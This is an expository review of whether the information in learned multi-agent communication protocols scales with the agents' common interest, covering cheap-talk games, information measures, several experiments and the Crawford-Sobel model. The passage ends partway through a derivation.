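# Whether Learned Communication Protocols Carry Information in Proportion to the Agents' Common Interest

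## The hypothesis and the game used to test it

Emergent communication is a branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how agents come to exchange meaningful messages without anyone giving them a language. The agents, usually neural networks or simpler learning programs, play a game many times, receive a reward after each round, and adjust their behaviour to earn more of it. If messages help, the agents can learn or evolve a shared code, called an emergent protocol, that maps situations to messages and messages to acts.

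Much of the research on learned communication concerns agents that want exactly the same thing. In the representative studies described in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020), the agents share a single reward. In many real exchanges, the parties' interests only partly overlap. For example, a seller knows more about a used car than the buyer does, and the two agree on some things but disagree on the price. One hypothesis about such cases is that messages carry more information the more the agents want the same outcomes. This hypothesis has weaker and stronger forms, and evidence for a weak form can easily be mistaken for evidence for a strong one.

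### A game with three states

The usual test bed is the sender-receiver game, which the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969. One agent, the sender, sees a fact about the world (the state) and sends a message. The other, the receiver, sees only the message and chooses an act. The act and the state together set both agents' payoffs.

Suppose a parcel is equally likely to be in box 1, 2 or 3. The sender sees which box holds it and sends one of three messages, A, B or C. The receiver then opens one box. If it opens the right one, both agents earn 1; otherwise both earn 0. In the best outcome, each box has its own message, the receiver opens the matching box, and both agents earn 1 every time. The letters have no meaning beforehand, so all six ways of pairing letters with boxes work equally well.

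The messages are cheap talk, which means that they are non-binding, cannot be verified, and affect the sender's payoff only through what the receiver does in response. For example, a sender that uses A for box 1 could use it for box 2 instead with no direct effect on its payoff.

Game theorists analyse such games by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither agent gains by changing its own alone. The perfect code is one such equilibrium. Babbling is another, in which the messages carry no information about the state, the receiver ignores them, and the pair earns one third on average by guessing. Neither agent can improve on this alone, because informative messages don't help if the receiver ignores them, and paying attention doesn't help if the messages are uninformative. Babbling is an equilibrium in every cheap-talk game, whatever the agents want. Garrido-Merchán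 (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, concludes that a machine learning training run that ends with an unused channel may have converged correctly, but to the wrong equilibrium.

A partial code lies between the perfect code and babbling. The sender sends A for box 1 and B for both box 2 and box 3, and never uses C. The receiver opens box 1 on reading A and box 3 on reading anything else, so it finds the parcel two times in three. This is also an equilibrium. When the parcel is in box 2, no message would make the receiver open that box, so the sender gains nothing by changing its message. The receiver cannot do better either, because it cannot tell boxes 2 and 3 apart.

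### How agents learn a protocol from reward

At the start of training, the sender picks letters at random and the receiver opens boxes at random. Suppose the parcel is in box 2, the sender happens to send C, and the receiver happens to open box 2. Both get a reward. Lazaridou and Baroni explain that a common learning rule called REINFORCE raises the weight of actions that led to a positive reward and lowers it otherwise. The sender becomes slightly more likely to send C when it sees the parcel in box 2, and the receiver becomes slightly more likely to open box 2 when it reads C. This pairing then recurs slightly more often, and each further reward strengthens it.

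This process does not always end in the perfect code, even when the agents' interests are identical, so a weak protocol does not prove a conflict of interest. *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* (Skyrms, 2008) reviews the mathematics of a model of evolution in which strategies that earn more than average spread through a population. The model is also a limiting case of reinforcement learning. With two equally likely states, almost every starting point leads to full signalling. With three, as in the parcel game, a non-negligible set of starting points leads to the partial code, and the population stays there.

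### Counting information in bits

To say how much a protocol conveys, researchers often use mutual information: how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, in bits. For the state S and the message M,

I(S;M) = H(S) − H(S|M),

where H(S) is the uncertainty about the state before the message arrives and H(S|M) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Three equally likely boxes give H(S) = log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

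With the perfect code, the receiver has no uncertainty left after reading the message, so the mutual information is 1.58 bits, the maximum possible in this game.

With the partial code, message A arrives one time in three and identifies the box. Message B arrives two times in three and leaves two equally likely boxes, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is ⅔ × 1 = 0.667 bits, so the mutual information is 1.585 − 0.667 ≈ 0.92 bits, compared with zero for babbling.

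Payoff and information do not rise in proportion here. The partial code raises the payoff from one third, the result of guessing, to two thirds, which is half of the possible gain because the maximum is 1. But it carries 58 per cent of the possible bits. So a study that finds a linear relationship between common interest and payoff has not shown that the relationship between common interest and information is also linear.

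The measured amount of information also depends on which variables are compared. *Communication and Common Interest* (Godfrey-Smith and Martínez, 2013) calculates mutual information between the state and the receiver's act, because a sender can send informative messages that the receiver ignores. The act cannot carry more information about the state than the message did, so this measure counts only information the receiver used. Other studies use speaker consistency, which compares an agent's messages with its own actions.

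A conflict of interest can produce the same 0.92 bits that faulty learning does. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* describes a three-state game in which the agents agree on the best act only in state 3. In states 1 and 2 the sender prefers act 3, which gives the sender 10 and the receiver 8. If the receiver knew the state, it would choose act 1 in state 1 and act 2 in state 2, getting 10 and leaving the sender with 2. The sender therefore uses one message for both states. Given that message, act 1 and act 2 are each right half the time and would earn the receiver 5 on average, so it does better to choose act 3 and get 8.

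### Three readings of the hypothesis

The hypothesis can mean at least three things.

- **Necessity:** agents develop an informative protocol only if they have some common interest. Below that point there is only babbling.
- **More brings more:** if common interest rises, information rises, or at least does not fall. The curve may be steep in one place and flat in another.
- **Strict proportion:** information is a constant multiple of common interest. Twice the common interest brings twice the bits, and none brings none.

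Strict proportion implies the other two readings. "More brings more" does not imply necessity, since information can rise steadily with common interest and still be above zero when the agents have none. A threshold also rules out strict proportion. If agents with a little in common send messages that carry no information, just as enemies do, the relation is not proportional, although information may still never fall as common interest rises.

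"More information" is also ambiguous. It can mean more bits in the protocol or a higher chance that any communication arises. For example, one training run in ten might succeed when common interest is low but reach the full 1.58 bits, while nine in ten succeed when common interest is high but stop at 0.92. Greater common interest would then make communication more likely but successful protocols less informative. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez separately report the share of games that have an informative equilibrium and the largest number of bits at any equilibrium they found. Both measures concern which equilibria exist, and learning agents may not reach them.

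Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021) word the hypothesis most strongly in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, where they write that "communication is proportional to cooperation". They probably mean, more loosely, that agents communicate more when they have more interests in common, and hardly at all beyond a certain level of conflict. Elsewhere in the paper they describe information transfer as inversely proportional to the conflict of interest, which is a different curve because it rises without limit as the conflict approaches zero. They also report that communication becomes negligible beyond a certain level of conflict, but under strict proportion that would not happen until the conflict was total.

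Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) had put that milder view in general terms a year earlier, in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. They wrote that cheap talk generally becomes more effective as preferences align, and that agents in pure conflict have no incentive to communicate, since if one agent wants a message heard, the other does not want to hear it.

An earlier paper, *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), offers evidence to the contrary. It compared self-interested agents, trained only on their own reward, with prosocial agents, trained on the sum of everyone's reward. Only the prosocial pairs used cheap talk effectively, and the paper takes this to suggest that "cooperation is necessary for language to emerge".

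That claim is similar to the necessity reading but stronger. Two bargainers who value the goods differently still share an interest, since neither earns anything without a deal. If they cannot learn to communicate, then some common interest is not enough, and "cooperation" means something close to a shared reward. Noukhovitch and colleagues disagree, arguing that partial common interest is enough. Both papers appeal to Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 economic model, but they interpret it differently. Cao and colleagues take it to predict that communication stops once interests diverge by a finite amount. Noukhovitch and colleagues think it predicts a gradual loss of information as interests diverge, with communication ending only when the gap grows too large.

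### The claim as a design limit

By 2026 some researchers were presenting the hypothesis as a rule for engineers. Garrido-Merchán derives "a hard limit that no architecture can exceed" from the 1982 model. He argues that if two agents' rewards partly conflict, a wider channel will not give them finer communication, because fine-grained messages are not an equilibrium of their game. A designer who wants a richer protocol has to align the rewards, deduct reward for sending messages, or let one agent commit in advance.

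In *Agents That Model Agents*, Chergui, Fernández-Martínez and colleagues (2026) apply the limit to large language models that manage mobile networks. One of their five design principles is "Alignment, not bandwidth, bounds communication". They express the bound in bits and put the usable capacity at zero once the agents' preferred acts lie a quarter of the scale apart. Their case study uses real language models to examine how far an agent should trust its peers and how deeply it should reason about them. The paper reports that capacity behaves as predicted, but it describes no experiment in which the researchers changed the agents' goals and measured the messages, so the support for this principle comes from the 1982 theorem.

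A theorem about equilibria applies to learning agents only if training ends in an equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán asserts that an informative protocol will not survive training unless it is an equilibrium, but there is reason to doubt this as a general rule. Noukhovitch and colleagues observe that their agents generally never settled on one policy, and they cite Elliott Wagner's proof that agents whose behaviour never converges can keep transferring some information even when one agent's gain is the other's loss.

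The theorem also sets only an upper limit. Babbling is possible at every level of common interest, so the theorem doesn't establish how close to the limit learning agents will come. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) proves that agents with aligned interests reach at least a minimum level of welfare when the sender learns by Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of what each choice is worth.

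### How studies vary common interest

To test the hypothesis, researchers need a way to turn common interest up and down, and each group has built its own.

Noukhovitch and colleagues use a game in which a sender and a receiver each have a target point on a circle, and each wants the receiver's action to land near its own target. The researchers set the distance between the two targets, which they call the bias. At 0° the agents want the same thing, and at 180° every gain for one is a loss for the other.

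Godfrey-Smith and Martínez draw payoffs at random, then measure how closely the agents' preference rankings agree. For each state, they count the pairs of acts that sender and receiver rank in opposite order and convert the count into a score from 0 (every ranking reversed) to 1 (every ranking identical).

Cao and colleagues use reward sharing, which keeps the game the same but trains each agent on a weighted sum of both agents' rewards. Their paired experiments either give the other agent's reward no weight or weight both rewards equally. These two settings can reveal a difference, but they cannot test strict proportion because any two points lie on a straight line.

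Experiments with evolved robots vary genetic relatedness. Selection favours a robot's genes when its behaviour helps other carriers of the same genes, so close relatives have more to gain from informing each other than unrelated robots do.

A newer variant uses the angle between the sender's and receiver's reward vectors. In *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (2026), the receiver collects apples while the sender's preference shifts from apples towards diamonds. The wider the angle, the less often the sender's advice comes from the policy best for the receiver. This result concerns whose interests the advice serves, not how many bits it contains.

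None of these scales converts into another. Nobody can say what angle on the circle corresponds to a ranking score of 0.5, or whether half-siblings have half as much in common as clones in the sense that matters for signalling. This is a small problem for the claim that more common interest brings more information, which needs only an order from less common interest to more. Strict proportion also needs a true zero and equal steps, so a change of scale can create or destroy it. For example, information that is proportional to a score is not proportional to the square of that score. Even the zero is open to argument, because two agents can rank every act in opposite order and still share a second-best act that both like almost as much as their favourite. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez therefore added a second, stricter measure of conflict.

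## Measuring how much information messages carry

Information is easy to measure in the parcel game, where the sender only sends and the receiver sees only the message. In many of the games that machine learning researchers build, both agents act, both see part of the situation, and a message may not change anyone's behaviour. One measure of information can then be high while another is zero, so a researcher who picks the wrong measure may miss a real link between common interest and information, or find a false one.

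In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) set two conditions for communication. The speaker's messages must depend in some way on what it observes or does (positive signalling), and the listener must behave differently because of a message (positive listening). They acknowledge that their formal definitions are very loose and that most agents with a channel will meet them to some degree, so it is more useful to measure how strongly agents signal and listen. They also trained agents that signalled even though their listeners almost entirely ignored the messages.

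### Speaker consistency

Speaker consistency is a measure of positive signalling. Lowe and colleagues define it as the mutual information between an agent's messages and its own actions:

SC = Σₐ Σₘ p(a,m) log [ p(a,m) / (p(a) p(m)) ]

Here p(a,m) is the share of rounds in which the speaker sends message m and then takes action a, while p(a) and p(m) are the shares of rounds with action a and with message m. If messages and actions are unrelated, p(a,m) equals p(a) × p(m), so every logarithm is zero and the sum is zero. Base-2 logarithms give the sum in bits. Lowe and colleagues use natural logarithms, which give it in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

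An earlier version comes from Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted a score between 0 and 1:

SC = ½ × [ average over m of (1 − H(A|m)/Hₘₐₓ) + average over a of (1 − H(M|a)/Hₘₐₓ) ]

H(A|m) is the uncertainty about the speaker's action after message m, H(M|a) is the uncertainty about its message given action a, and Hₘₐₓ is the largest uncertainty possible with that number of actions or messages. The first half of the formula is high if the message predicts the action, and the second is high if the action predicts the message. The paper's formula sums the terms, which could take the total well above 1, so Jaques and colleagues presumably meant to average them.

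The two versions can give different results. Suppose a speaker has two equally likely actions and four messages, and uses a different pair of messages interchangeably for each action. The message always reveals the action, so the mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum. The normalised score is only 0.75, because the action does not determine which of the two synonyms the speaker chooses.

Mutual information and the normalised score differ even more for a speaker that always takes the same action and sends the same message. The mutual information is zero because there is no uncertainty to remove. But the action and message predict each other perfectly, so the normalised score is 1 if the average covers only the symbols and actions the agent uses. This matters for the hypothesis because agents with little common interest may well settle into such a routine.

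### From the speaker to the listener

A small example shows how far signalling and listening can come apart. Two agents each choose left or right. The speaker picks either side with equal probability and truthfully announces its choice before both of them act. Half of all rounds combine the message "left" with the speaker going left, and the other half combine "right" with going right. Speaker consistency is

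2 × 0.5 × log₂ [ 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5) ] = 1 bit.

But the listener ignores the message and tosses a coin to choose its action. Each of the four combinations of message and action then occurs in a quarter of the rounds, as expected if the two are unrelated, so the mutual information between them is 0 bits.

Now suppose the listener goes where the speaker announced 90 per cent of the time. The two matching combinations make up 0.45 of the rounds each, and the two others 0.05 each:

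2 × 0.45 × log₂ (0.45 / 0.25) + 2 × 0.05 × log₂ (0.05 / 0.25) ≈ 0.76 − 0.23 = 0.53 bits.

Speaker consistency is still 1 bit, because the speaker has not changed.

A listener that follows the message 90 per cent of the time is four fifths of the way from choosing at random to always following it, but the message carries only 0.53 bits, about half of the maximum. At 75 per cent, which is halfway, it carries 0.19 bits. So even if listeners' reliability rose steadily with common interest, the information would rise slowly at first and then faster, rather than in strict proportion.

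Jaques and colleagues define instantaneous coordination as the mutual information between one agent's message and another agent's next action. The formula is the same as for speaker consistency, except that a is now the listener's action. It measures positive listening, but it can miss an attentive listener. In a simplified version of an example from Lowe and colleagues, both agents can see whether the listener will earn more in this round by going the same way as the speaker or the opposite way, and the two kinds of round are equally common. After hearing "left", an attentive listener therefore goes left half the time and right half the time. Across all rounds, its actions look unrelated to the messages, so instantaneous coordination is zero.

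The measure can also be too high if something other than listening links the message to the listener's action. If both agents see the same payoffs, for example, the payoffs can influence both the speaker's message and the listener's action, making the two correlate even if the listener never reads the message. Lowe and colleagues treat a positive value as sufficient evidence of listening, but that holds only if nothing else links the two.

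Their own measure, the causal influence of communication, deals with both problems by experiment. The researcher holds one game fixed, gives the listener each possible message in turn, and records how likely each action becomes. For that game,

CIC = Σₘ Σₐ π(m) π(a|m) log [ π(a|m) / p(a) ],

where π(m) is the probability that the speaker would send m, π(a|m) is the probability that the listener responds with a, and p(a) is the listener's average probability of a over all the messages. The researcher then averages the result over many games. In the left-and-right example with two kinds of round, the listener's response to each message is certain once the kind of round is fixed, so the causal influence is 1 bit even though instantaneous coordination is zero.

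In sender-receiver games, the probability π(m) comes from the sender's policy in the current state. A sender with a perfect code always sends the same message in a given state. If the researcher holds the state fixed, the message never varies and the formula gives zero, however closely the receiver follows it. Weighting each message by how often the sender uses it across all states fixes this.

### Why acts cannot carry more than messages

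Godfrey-Smith and Martínez's measure for sender-receiver games, the mutual information between the state S and the receiver's act A, is

I(S;A) = H(S) − H(S|A).

The mutual information between states and acts is above zero only if the sender's messages depend on the state and the receiver's acts depend on the messages, so it reflects both signalling and listening.

To see why it cannot exceed I(S;M), the information in the messages, imagine an observer who wants to know the state and learns both the message and the act. If the observer learns the message first, the act adds nothing, because the receiver chose it from the message alone. The total is therefore I(S;M). If the observer learns the act first, it gains I(S;A), and the message may then add something more, written I(S;M|A), which is never negative. The order cannot change the total, so

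I(S;M) = I(S;A) + I(S;M|A) ≥ I(S;A).

In the parcel game, suppose the sender uses the perfect code but the receiver opens box 3 on reading either B or C. The messages carry 1.58 bits, but the acts carry only 0.92, because an observer who sees the receiver open box 3 can't tell whether the parcel was in box 2 or box 3. The receiver did not use the other 0.67 bits in the messages.

The argument depends on the receiver having no other source of information about the state. If the receiver can observe part of the state directly, its acts may carry much information that did not come from the messages. Researchers then have to intervene on the messages to find out what the channel contributed.

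A high I(S;A) also does not mean that the receiver does well. A receiver that always opens box 2 when the parcel is in box 1, box 3 when it is in box 2, and box 1 when it is in box 3 never finds the parcel. Its acts still identify the state perfectly and carry the full 1.58 bits.

| Measure | What it compares | Evidence of | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information of state and message | What the sender saw and what it sent | Positive signalling | Whether anyone uses the message |
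| Speaker consistency | The speaker's message and its own action | Positive signalling | Messages about anything other than the speaker's next action |
| Instantaneous coordination | The speaker's message and the listener's next action | Positive listening | Responses that depend on the situation |
| Causal influence of communication | The listener's actions under different messages | Positive listening | Whether the message depends on the state |
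| Mutual information of state and act | What the sender saw and what the receiver did | Both, if the receiver has no other source | Whether the act was a good one |

### Matrix games in which the messages had no effect

Lowe and colleagues tested several of these measures on matrix games, in which two agents act at the same time and each has a table giving its reward for every combination of actions. Both agents see both tables. Before acting, one agent sends a message, and the other reads it and sends one back. The games had two, four and eight actions per agent, and four, six and ten possible messages. The agents learned by REINFORCE, and their interests only partly overlapped.

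At first the agents played the same payoff table in every round, and their messages stayed uninformative. Speaker consistency was 0.000 in the prisoner's dilemma, where each agent earns more by defecting whatever the other does. It was also 0.000 in the battle of the sexes, where the agents want to meet but prefer different places, and 0.011 nats in matching pennies, where one agent's gain is the other's loss. These games differ widely in common interest, but the results don't show that common interest has no effect on information, because the agents had little to tell each other. When the table never changes, an agent can adapt to the other's behaviour without reading messages. A test of the hypothesis therefore needs a game in which the speaker knows something that the listener does not.

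The researchers then drew a new table at random for every round, which made the other agent's action harder to predict. Speaker consistency rose to about 0.2 nats in the smallest games and about 0.5 in the larger ones, while agents that sent random messages scored almost nothing. Plots of the agents' behaviour showed one agent clearly announcing its next action. These results met the standards for emergent communication used in much earlier work.

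The messages had almost no effect on the listeners. The reported causal influence averaged 1.408 in the smallest games, but the minimum with four messages is 1.386, the natural logarithm of 4. A listener that ignored every message would score exactly that. The value was within 2 per cent of the minimum in 89 per cent of the smallest games and 99.9 per cent of the largest.

Lowe and colleagues trained agents under three altered conditions to find out where the consistency came from. The table gives the speaker consistency in nats.

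| Training condition | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Agents receive random messages in place of the real ones | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| No training of the message output | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

Scrambling the messages throughout training prevented them from influencing any agent, but speaker consistency hardly changed. The agents' rewards hardly changed either, averaging 1.42 with scrambled messages and 1.43 without in the smallest games. The messages' usefulness therefore cannot explain why they correlated with the agents' actions.

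The agents' design explains the consistency between their messages and actions. Each agent had one neural network with shared layers and separate outputs for its action and its message. To choose actions well, the network had to represent situations that call for different actions in clearly different ways. The message output used the same representation, so different actions tended to come with different messages, even when the message output had random, untrained weights. When the researchers gave messages and actions separate networks, most of the consistency disappeared.

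This does not explain why the listeners made no use of a signal that was accidental but informative. Lowe and colleagues trained additional small networks to predict an agent's action from what its opponent could see, and the predictions were not significantly worse without the message. Both agents already knew both reward tables, which revealed about as much as the message did.

The same pattern appeared when agents played repeatedly, remembered the previous five rounds and learned by a different method. Lowe and colleagues suspect that this failure can happen wherever actions and messages share network layers, which is a common design, but they do not claim that the failure itself is common. If such agents were used to test the hypothesis, speaker consistency could reflect the network's design more than the agents' interests.

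### Rewarding agents for influence

Jaques and colleagues studied agents in two more complex games, where agents are strongly tempted to exploit each other. Five agents move around a grid and earn 1 for every apple they collect. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and an agent cannot pick apples while it cleans, so each agent earns more if the others do the cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where more of them remain. Each agent gains in the short term by picking quickly, but the group collects more if everyone holds back. All the agents would benefit from learning to cooperate, so they have some interests in common.

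Jaques and colleagues gave every agent a message channel. At each step, an agent could send one symbol, which all the others received at the next step. They first trained each agent only on its own reward. These self-interested agents made almost no use of the channel, since listeners did not respond to particular symbols with particular actions. Jaques and colleagues note that this agrees with cheap-talk theory, and they describe Crawford and Sobel's 1982 model as showing that information is "proportional to the amount of common interest". Noukhovitch and colleagues also used the word "proportional" three years later.

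The researchers then added a reward for influence, which applied only to the part of the agent that chose messages. For speaker k and each listener j, it is

D_KL [ p(aⱼ | mₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) ],

where D_KL measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another. The first set gives the listener's likely actions after the message it received, in its situation sⱼ. The second gives the average over the messages the speaker could have sent instead. The further the real message shifts the listener's behaviour, the more the speaker earns. Averaged over the speaker's messages, this equals the mutual information between the message and the listener's next action in that situation, so the reward encourages almost the same thing that causal influence measures.

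The part of each agent that chose actions still learned only from apples and fines. Listeners therefore gained nothing by following a message unless it helped them, so a speaker could influence them only by sending useful messages. Agents with the influence reward had higher speaker consistency than those with the plain channel, meaning that their symbols revealed their own actions more clearly. They also collected more apples. By the end of training, their collective reward was 166 in Cleanup and 951 in Harvest, compared with 89 and 485 for standard agents.

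The speaker-consistency result alone would be weak evidence, given what Lowe and colleagues found a year later. But there is also evidence that agents listened, because instantaneous coordination was high at moments when influence was at least average. Those moments made up less than 10 per cent of all steps, and the researchers reported the value for the best-coordinated pair of agents, so coordination over the whole game and all pairs would be lower.

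Jaques and colleagues argue that influence benefited the listeners. Across 100 combinations of settings and starting conditions, agents that others influenced more tended to get higher rewards, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This fits their argument but does not prove it, since a training run that goes well for other reasons could produce both attentive listeners and high rewards. They also note that their agents met repeatedly, so a speaker that sent unreliable messages would lose its influence, which might not happen in a single encounter.

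The experiments do not test the hypothesis directly, because the researchers did not compare games with more and less common interest. The self-interested agents shared some interests but failed to communicate, while agents given an extra incentive in the same games learned to do so. Part of the original failure may therefore have been a failure of learning, so it is not clear evidence for Cao and colleagues' view that partial common interest is not enough.

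The result could also mean that the influence reward changed the speakers' incentives. In Cleanup, the best results came when the message-sending part of the agent was rewarded only for influence, not for apples. Such a speaker gains nothing by misleading a listener to get more apples, so the extra reward arguably brought the two agents' interests closer together. None of the scales of common interest described earlier would show how much closer.

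These measures can miss communication that happens through actions, as it did in an earlier experiment in the same paper that had no message channel. One agent in Cleanup, trained with a reward for influencing others through its actions, learned to move only when it was going after an apple. When it moved, a neighbour could infer that there was an apple outside the neighbour's own field of view.

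### Why competition between teams is a different matter

*On Emergent Communication in Competitive Multi-Agent Teams* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports more informative protocols under competition, which may look like a counterexample. The experiments used a guessing game for two agents, one of which sees an object with a colour, a style and a shape. The other agent has to name two of these attributes without seeing the object, so it asks questions in an invented code, and its partner answers. Both receive the same reward, which depends on whether the final guess is right.

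Liang and colleagues then set two such teams against each other. In some versions, the penalty for a wrong guess was ten times larger if the other team guessed correctly. In others, each team could overhear the other's conversation or see its task. Speaker consistency between the questioner's messages and its own final guess averaged 0.701 in the best competitive version, compared with 0.631 for a single team with no rival. Instantaneous coordination, which compared one partner's messages with the other's guess, rose from 0.675 to as much as 0.834.

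These numbers are not evidence against the hypothesis, because the speaker and the listener were on the same team and had complete common interest, with identical rewards, in every version. The versions differed in the relation between the teams, which did not send messages to each other. To test the hypothesis with this game, researchers would have to create a conflict of interest between the agent that asks and the agent that answers.

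The rise in speaker consistency is also small. The single team and the best competitive version differed by less than the standard deviation over ten runs, which was 0.114 for both. Two competitive versions scored below the single team. The researchers also trained two teams with no contact between them and kept the better one. This is a fairer comparison because the competitive figures also come from the winner of a pair. That team reached 0.683, almost as high as the best competitive result.

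### High reward without shared meanings

Information is awkward to measure, but reward is not a reliable substitute. *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) shows that agents with identical interests can earn the maximum reward without understanding each other.

Their game has two states, red and green, and two actions, opening or closing a switch. Each state has one right action, which gives both agents a reward of 1. The other action gives both a reward of −1. Each agent sometimes sends and sometimes receives. The agents do not know beforehand which action is right, and the sender never sees what the receiver does. The signal and the reward are the only things that both agents observe.

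After 10,000 rounds, pairs of agents earned an average of 1.00, the maximum. The researchers then checked whether the sender would have chosen the same action as the receiver if it had read the same signal. Over 1,000 repetitions of the experiment, their choices matched in only 49 per cent of rounds. They nearly always matched in about 40 per cent of the repetitions and almost never matched in another 40 per cent.

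This can happen because each agent learns to send and to receive separately. Two agents, Ann and Bob, have to be able to read each other's signals, but nothing makes them use the same code. Ann may send X for red while Bob sends X for green. Each reads the other's signals correctly and always does the right thing, although Ann would do the wrong thing if she received her own signal.

When a third agent joined an established pair, the average reward recovered only to 0.80 over another 10,000 rounds, because no single reading of X suited both Ann and Bob. Groups of three that all interacted from the start earned 0.99, and the receiver did what the sender would have done in 98 per cent of rounds. In these groups, the third agent has to read both partners with one set of rules, so those partners have to send alike. Starting with three agents did not help if two of them never interacted.

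The hypothesis concerns information and does not require shared meanings, so these misunderstandings are not evidence against it. They can, however, lead researchers to underestimate how much information messages carry. Suppose Ann and Bob use opposite codes for two equally likely states, red and green. The receiver knows who sent each message, so the receiver's acts carry 1 bit about the state, which is the maximum. But a researcher who puts both agents' messages into one table, without recording the sender, will find X as often with red as with green and conclude that the messages carry 0 bits. Researchers should therefore measure each speaker's messages separately.

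Reward can also come from something other than communication. In *Reinforcement Communication Learning in Different Social Network Structures* (Dubova, Moskvichev and Goldstone, 2020), ten agents played a coordination game in pairs, earning a reward when their actions matched and a penalty for repeating the same action too often. Agents arranged in a ring, each with two neighbours, earned more than agents in any other network. Yet their actions and signals were less coordinated than those of agents in a fully connected group. Dubova and colleagues suggest that the ring agents had learned mainly to avoid the penalty by varying their actions.

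In random networks, agents with more partners used their signals less consistently, even though every pair received the same reward for matching actions. A study comparing two groups with different levels of common interest would therefore need to use the same network for both. Otherwise, researchers might mistake an effect of the network for an effect of common interest.

### What a test of the hypothesis needs

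A suitable measure has to cover both what senders reveal and how receivers use it. In a sender-receiver game, the simplest way is to report the mutual information between state and message, I(S;M), and between state and action, I(S;A). If I(S;M) falls as common interest falls, senders are revealing less. If only I(S;A) falls, senders reveal as much as before but receivers are using the messages less. In games where the listener has other sources of information, researchers need to change the messages and observe how the listener's actions change.

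Removing the channel from trained agents is an unreliable way to measure how much information their messages carry. Lowe and colleagues warn that neural networks can fail when their input is unfamiliar, even if the missing messages contained nothing useful. They recommend training one set of agents with a channel and another without it from the beginning.

The measure also has to mean the same thing after the payoffs change, because most studies vary common interest by changing the payoffs. This rules out reward as a measure of information. If the experimenter doubles every payoff in the parcel game, the same code earns twice as much but still carries 1.58 bits. Changing the payoffs can also distort speaker consistency. If the new payoffs lead the speaker to take the same action every time, the mutual-information form of speaker consistency falls to zero, no matter how much the messages reveal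 about the state.

I(S;A) has a similar weakness. Suppose new payoffs make box 3 the best choice for both agents whenever the parcel is in box 2 or box 3. A receiver that could see the parcel would now use only two acts, so I(S;A) would fall from 1.58 bits to 0.92 bits without any loss in communication. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing payoffs so that each state has a different best act for the receiver, or by comparing the result with what a fully informed receiver would do.

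The number and frequency of the states also matter, because they set the maximum. Dividing I(S;M) by H(S) gives the share of the uncertainty that the messages remove, which is 58 per cent for the partial code in the parcel game. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 181 publications, lists this ratio as "effectiveness". It also lists a normalised mutual information, which divides by the average of H(S) and H(M), the uncertainty about the message, and gives 73 per cent for the same code. This second measure falls when a sender uses several words for one state, even if the receiver understands all of them, so the share of H(S) is easier to interpret when testing the hypothesis.

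Finally, researchers need to know what score to expect from agents that do not communicate. When Lowe and colleagues replaced the agents' messages with random ones, speaker consistency over 1,000 test games was 0.001 nats with two actions, 0.008 with four and 0.016 with eight. True mutual information would be zero in each case, but in a limited sample some random messages and actions occur together more often than others by chance, and the resulting error grows with the number of possible message-action combinations. These values are much smaller than the trained agents' scores, but near the point where communication is supposed to disappear, this error could be mistaken for communication.

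## What rational players would say: the Crawford-Sobel model

Most claims about common interest and information are based on the economic model in Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), a sender-receiver game in which the players' interests partly align. Its best-known version has an exact solution, so we can calculate how many bits fully rational players could exchange at each level of conflict.

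Suppose an engineer knows what a repair will cost, and a finance officer decides how much to grant. The cost t is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 1 million. The officer wants the grant a to equal the cost, while the engineer wants it to exceed the cost by a fixed amount b, the bias. Each player's payoff falls with the square of the distance between the grant and the amount that player wants:

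officer's payoff = −(a − t)²

engineer's payoff = −(a − t − b)²

Both players know the bias, and the engineer's message is cheap talk.

### Why full honesty unravels

Suppose the bias is 0.1 and the officer believes every report. If the cost is 0.5, the engineer reports 0.6 and gets the grant she wants. An officer who expects this will subtract 0.1 from every report, but then the engineer gains by adding 0.2 instead.

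If the engineer has any bias above zero, no code can reveal the exact cost in equilibrium. If every cost had its own message, the officer would work out the cost and grant exactly that amount. An engineer with a cost of 0.5 would then send the message for 0.6, and even a smaller bias would give the engineer a reason to exaggerate.

Vague messages can remain credible because they prevent the sender from exaggerating by a small amount. Suppose there are only two messages, "low" and "high", and the officer grants 0.15 after the first and 0.65 after the second. An engineer with a cost of 0.1 wants 0.2. She truthfully reports "low" because 0.15 is slightly less than she wants, while 0.65 is far too much.

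The engineer picks the message whose grant is closest to t + b. Lower costs therefore go with lower grants, and each message covers an unbroken range of costs. Crawford and Sobel prove that in every equilibrium, the sender in effect reveals only which interval the state lies in.

### Where the cut-offs lie

The scale runs from 0 to 1, and the boundaries between the intervals are x₁, x₂ and so on. If the officer learns only that the cost lies between xᵢ₋₁ and xᵢ, his best grant is the midpoint, (xᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ)/2.

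An engineer whose cost is exactly xᵢ must be indifferent between the messages on either side. If she strictly preferred the upper one, so would engineers with slightly lower costs, and the boundary would be in the wrong place. The grant she wants, xᵢ + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints:

xᵢ + b = ½ × [ (xᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ)/2 + (xᵢ + xᵢ₊₁)/2 ]

Multiplying both sides by 4 and rearranging gives

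xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁) + 4b.

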